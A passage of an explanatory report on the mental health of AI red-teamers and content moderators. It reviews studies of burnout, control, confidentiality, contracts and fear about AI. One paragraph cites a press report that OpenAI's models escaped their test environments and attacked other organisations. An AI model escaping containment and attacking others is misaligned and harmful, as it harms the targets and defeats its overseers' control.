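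The surveys ran for 18 months, but each person's records cover a shorter period. On average, people took the first survey about two months into the job and the last nearly 14 months in. Only 131 people took all three.

| Average score of the 131 | First survey | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary trauma (10 to 50) | 20.2 | 20.4 | 21.2 |
| Burnout (10 to 50) | 16.9 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| Satisfaction from helping others (10 to 50) | 45.2 | 44.6 | 43.6 |
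| Resilience (0 to 40) | 35.7 | 35.1 | 34.9 |

Savio and colleagues emphasize that secondary trauma, the programme's main target, did not rise significantly. They describe this as evidence of a protective effect, though they acknowledge that they can't prove one. All four measures worsened slightly. Secondary trauma rose by 1.0 point and burnout by 1.2. The main difference is that the trauma scores varied more, so their rise could more easily be due to chance. Average scores for trauma and burnout stayed in the range that the questionnaire's makers call low.

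The study had no control group, so nobody knows how these moderators would have done without the programme. The paper relies on a comparison in which they scored higher for resilience than ambulance crews and combat troops in other studies. That result is less impressive because TaskUs selects moderators with a psychological test meant to predict who will cope. All six authors work for TaskUs, which employs the moderators and runs the programme.

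Some people missed the third survey because they had joined too late to take it, but others may have left the company or stopped responding. The paper's averages imply that the 180 people who missed it had an average burnout score of about 19.4 at the second survey, compared with 17.7 for those who completed all three. If some of the 180 left because they were struggling, the later figures look better than they should.

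General stress may also have risen. The paper reports no significant change, but TaskUs added the stress questions late, and no one answered them at both the first and third time points. The 110 newcomers averaged 12.0 out of 40 for stress and the 131 longer-serving moderators averaged 15.1, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Since the two groups are different people, something other than the job could explain it.

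Savio and colleagues argue that a control group would be unethical because it would deny people a necessary protection, but the study was meant to find out whether the programme protects people. Brooks and colleagues' review of 28 studies found no demonstrated benefit from resilience programmes in similar jobs. The company could also create a comparison group fairly, without leaving anyone out. If it can't train every team at once, it could decide by lottery which teams start in January and which in July, and compare them in June.

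### Control, results and confidentiality

Investigators of child sexual abuse see some of the worst material there is. Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues (2023), in *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material*, surveyed 500 of them in the United States, along with forensic examiners and others in the criminal justice system. How long people had done the work and how many days a month they viewed the material had almost no connection with their mental health. Violent material went with slightly more trauma symptoms. (The paper's detailed results also link viewing many videos with slightly more depression and anxiety, which its summary leaves out.)

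Working conditions were more clearly linked to mental health. People with more control over the work assigned to them, and people who more often learned how their cases ended, had fewer symptoms of depression, anxiety and trauma. Having a wellness programme, talking to colleagues on the same case and taking breaks from the material were also each linked to better mental health. The links with control and case outcomes were modest, and neither would account for more than about 4 per cent of the differences between people.

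All these findings are associations at one point in time, among people who heard about the survey mainly through conferences, training and a mailing list. Control may protect people, or managers may give more of it to those who are coping well. Police forces with a wellness programme may also have better managers and more staff. People who had left the job because of the material were unlikely to be in the survey, which could hide an effect of exposure. Still, letting testers choose some of their tasks and telling them what became of their findings would take little effort. A red team can report back more easily than the police can because it doesn't have to wait for a trial.

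Spence and DeMarco asked their 160 moderators about counselling and other well-being services at work. Those who used the services had less secondary trauma than those who didn't (p = 0.036), but the two groups didn't differ significantly in general distress. The distress result only narrowly missed the usual threshold (p is about 0.07), so it would be unwise to conclude that counselling helps with trauma but not with distress. Moderators also chose whether to use the services, so the figures can't show what effect the services had. Users may include both those in the worst state and those who are generally good at looking after themselves.

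Worry about confidentiality was linked to moderators' well-being much more strongly than use of the services was. Moderators who had at least some concern that the service would not keep what they said confidential were more distressed, had more secondary trauma and reported lower well-being. This worry accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation in distress that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained, whereas using the services accounted for about 3 per cent of the equivalent variation in secondary trauma. Spence and DeMarco found no sign that the services helped worried moderators less than others, as would be expected if the worry kept people from speaking openly. People in a bad state may instead have more to hide, or an employer they distrust may cause both the worry and the distress.

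Whatever the explanation, an employer has good reason to use an outside provider, to tell staff in writing what it can learn from that provider, and to receive at most the number of appointments. According to Pendse and colleagues, some moderators avoided counselling for other reasons, either because they were afraid of traumatising the counsellor or because they preferred to leave work at work. They may be more willing to talk to a colleague who has seen the same things, or to try an exercise that doesn't involve describing what they saw.

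Six in ten of Spence and DeMarco's respondents thought the services made them feel valued or heard, and four in ten thought their mental health had improved. These opinions are a reason to keep services people like, but in the studies of blurred and softened material, people often felt protected when their scores showed no benefit.

Spence and DeMarco also found that moderators who tackled the source of a problem had less distress, while those who relied on avoidance, such as denial or drinking, had more. The paper contradicts itself on a third style, managing one's emotions, which it links first to less distress and then to more. Teaching everyone to tackle problems may not be enough. Testers can do that only with problems they have some power to change, and someone with 60 violent transcripts due by five o'clock has few options besides reading them. Distress may itself also push people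 towards avoidance.

### Contracts, pay and secrecy

Many of these protections depend on having an employer. Companies often hire red-teamers for a single project, which lets them recruit a wider range of people but usually leaves those people without health insurance or paid sick leave. Pendse and colleagues describe a contract moderator who had to ask full-time coworkers for money to see her psychiatrist.

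One proposal is an organisation for red-teamers like SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, which could bargain for time to debrief and for health insurance. Actors qualify for the union's insurance by earning roughly $27,540 or working 106 days. A tester who worked two days a week all year would reach only 104 days, so red-teamers would need a lower threshold that combines work for different AI companies. Until such an organisation exists, the company that commissions a red-teaming campaign could pay for counselling for everyone who takes part, whoever employs them.

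Outsourcing can also hold down pay. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that OpenAI had used outsourced workers in Kenya to make ChatGPT less toxic. In such an arrangement, the AI company decides what material workers read, how fast and at what price, while the supplier is responsible for their health. Their contract could set the hourly rate, the daily limit on violent material and the number of debriefings, so that suppliers can't win the work by cutting pay or protections.

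Secrecy agreements help to keep working jailbreaks from criminals, but a tester who can't tell where the secret ends may say nothing to anyone. Pendse and colleagues point out that such agreements usually cover the vulnerabilities and may not cover people's feelings about the work. An employer could remove the doubt with a few sentences like these:

> Prompts, model replies and unreleased features are confidential. You may talk to anyone about your pay, hours, health and how this work makes you feel. You may describe the material itself to a doctor, therapist or lawyer, but not details that would let someone repeat the attack.

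Deadlines make all of this harder. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees raised concerns months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The warning was about security rather than anyone's health, but a company that won't delay a release for a security problem seems unlikely to delay one so that a reviewer can take a day off.

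### Content, workload and fear about AI

Two press reports show why an employer needs to know what is troubling its staff before deciding how to help. On 22 September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that several people at the UK AI Security Institute had taken mental health leave. *“우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”* ("Are we making a monster?") (이, 2026), a South Korean newspaper's account of the report, links the anxiety and exhaustion among such researchers to studying the dangers that AI may pose to society. That is different from distress caused by reading violent transcripts, and the report gives no reason to think that limits on disturbing content would have kept those people at work.

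Some researchers at AI companies seem to have the same fear. *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (The News International, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, told the BBC that people still working there were frightened. Coxon sees "a strong chance" that AI will end humanity in the near term unless its development slows soon. One person's account can't show how common the fear is, but it shows that someone may find the work hard to bear even without reading anything gruesome.

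The other report, Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, describes a tiny group at OpenAI that had to search millions of ChatGPT users' messages and could not keep up with the disturbing ones. A former reader, whom the report calls Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. The content and the workload make each other worse. In a red-teaming campaign the suicidal user is usually invented, but these readers know that a real person typed the message and that they may have found it too late. A backlog of real messages might therefore cause moral injury that the same number of invented conversations would not. This is a hypothesis, and the report is not a study of the team's health.

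More people now do this kind of reading. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that, according to documents leaked to 404 Media, people read real ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models, some of which contain sensitive personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) says that hundreds of contractors are paid to do this. A red team that bases its scenarios on users' conversations, as the bakery did with its chat logs, gives some of its staff a similar task and should plan support for them.

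| Source of strain | What someone might keep thinking about | Likely to help | Unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | One particular reply | Reading less of it, days without it, debriefing | More pay for the same reading |
| Workload | The 300 transcripts still to read | More staff, a smaller scope, a later deadline | Blurred images |
| Fear about AI | What the model will do after release | Honest news about what happens to findings, a say in decisions, freedom to speak up | A move from violent material to spam |

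Several kinds of strain can affect the same person, and an ordinary well-being score doesn't separate them. Mitchell and colleagues used a simple method that employers could copy. Before asking about trauma symptoms, they asked people to think of a stressful experience from the past month and mark whether it came from abuse material, another kind of case, something else at work, or life outside work. A red-teaming programme could add "worry about what AI will do" to the list. Managers might find that content isn't the main problem. In earlier research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, police and child protection workers' stress had more to do with things like the atmosphere at work than with the abuse material.

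### Injury claims and the duty of care

Pendse and colleagues argue that mental health support is to red-teamers what protective clothing is to firefighters and chemical-resistant suits are to laboratory staff. Psychological harm is a foreseeable hazard of red-teaming, they argue, and employers are responsible for such hazards under modern workplace safety principles. AI companies can't easily claim to be unaware of the problem, since OpenAI's own paper on outside red-teaming recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent.

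Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish court's ruling that a moderator's mental illness was due to work, and Meta's settlement of a case that accused Facebook's parent company of failing to protect moderators from psychological injury. The Spanish court did not necessarily find that the employer had done anything wrong, and the Meta case ended without a judge deciding who was right. Neither case was about red-teaming, and a red-teamer's claim might be harder to prove because there is so little research on what writing attacks does to people. A tester who had mostly graded violent output could draw on the larger body of evidence about moderators.

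The threat of legal claims may also help keep that research scarce. Spence and DeMarco point out that publishing a study of employees' mental health can expose a company to legal challenges, so many companies keep their findings private. Public pressure is unlikely to make up for this, because harm to moderators and red-teamers happens out of sight, to people who have signed secrecy agreements and may be ashamed to talk about it. By contrast, the 1911 fire at New York's Triangle Shirtwaist factory killed 146 people in full view of the public and, as Pendse and colleagues recount, led to reform.

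Grading software already records which transcripts each person opens, so it could also keep an exposure log that counts violations by severity and date, much like the badge that records a radiographer's radiation dose. Managers could use the log to enforce limits, researchers could compare it with later symptoms, and a tester who fell ill two years later could support a claim with evidence of what the job had involved. But managers could also use it to see who reads slowly or often declines a subject, and moderators who distrust the confidentiality of their employer's services are already the most distressed. Testers should therefore get their own copy, and the company should agree in writing to keep the log out of performance reviews.
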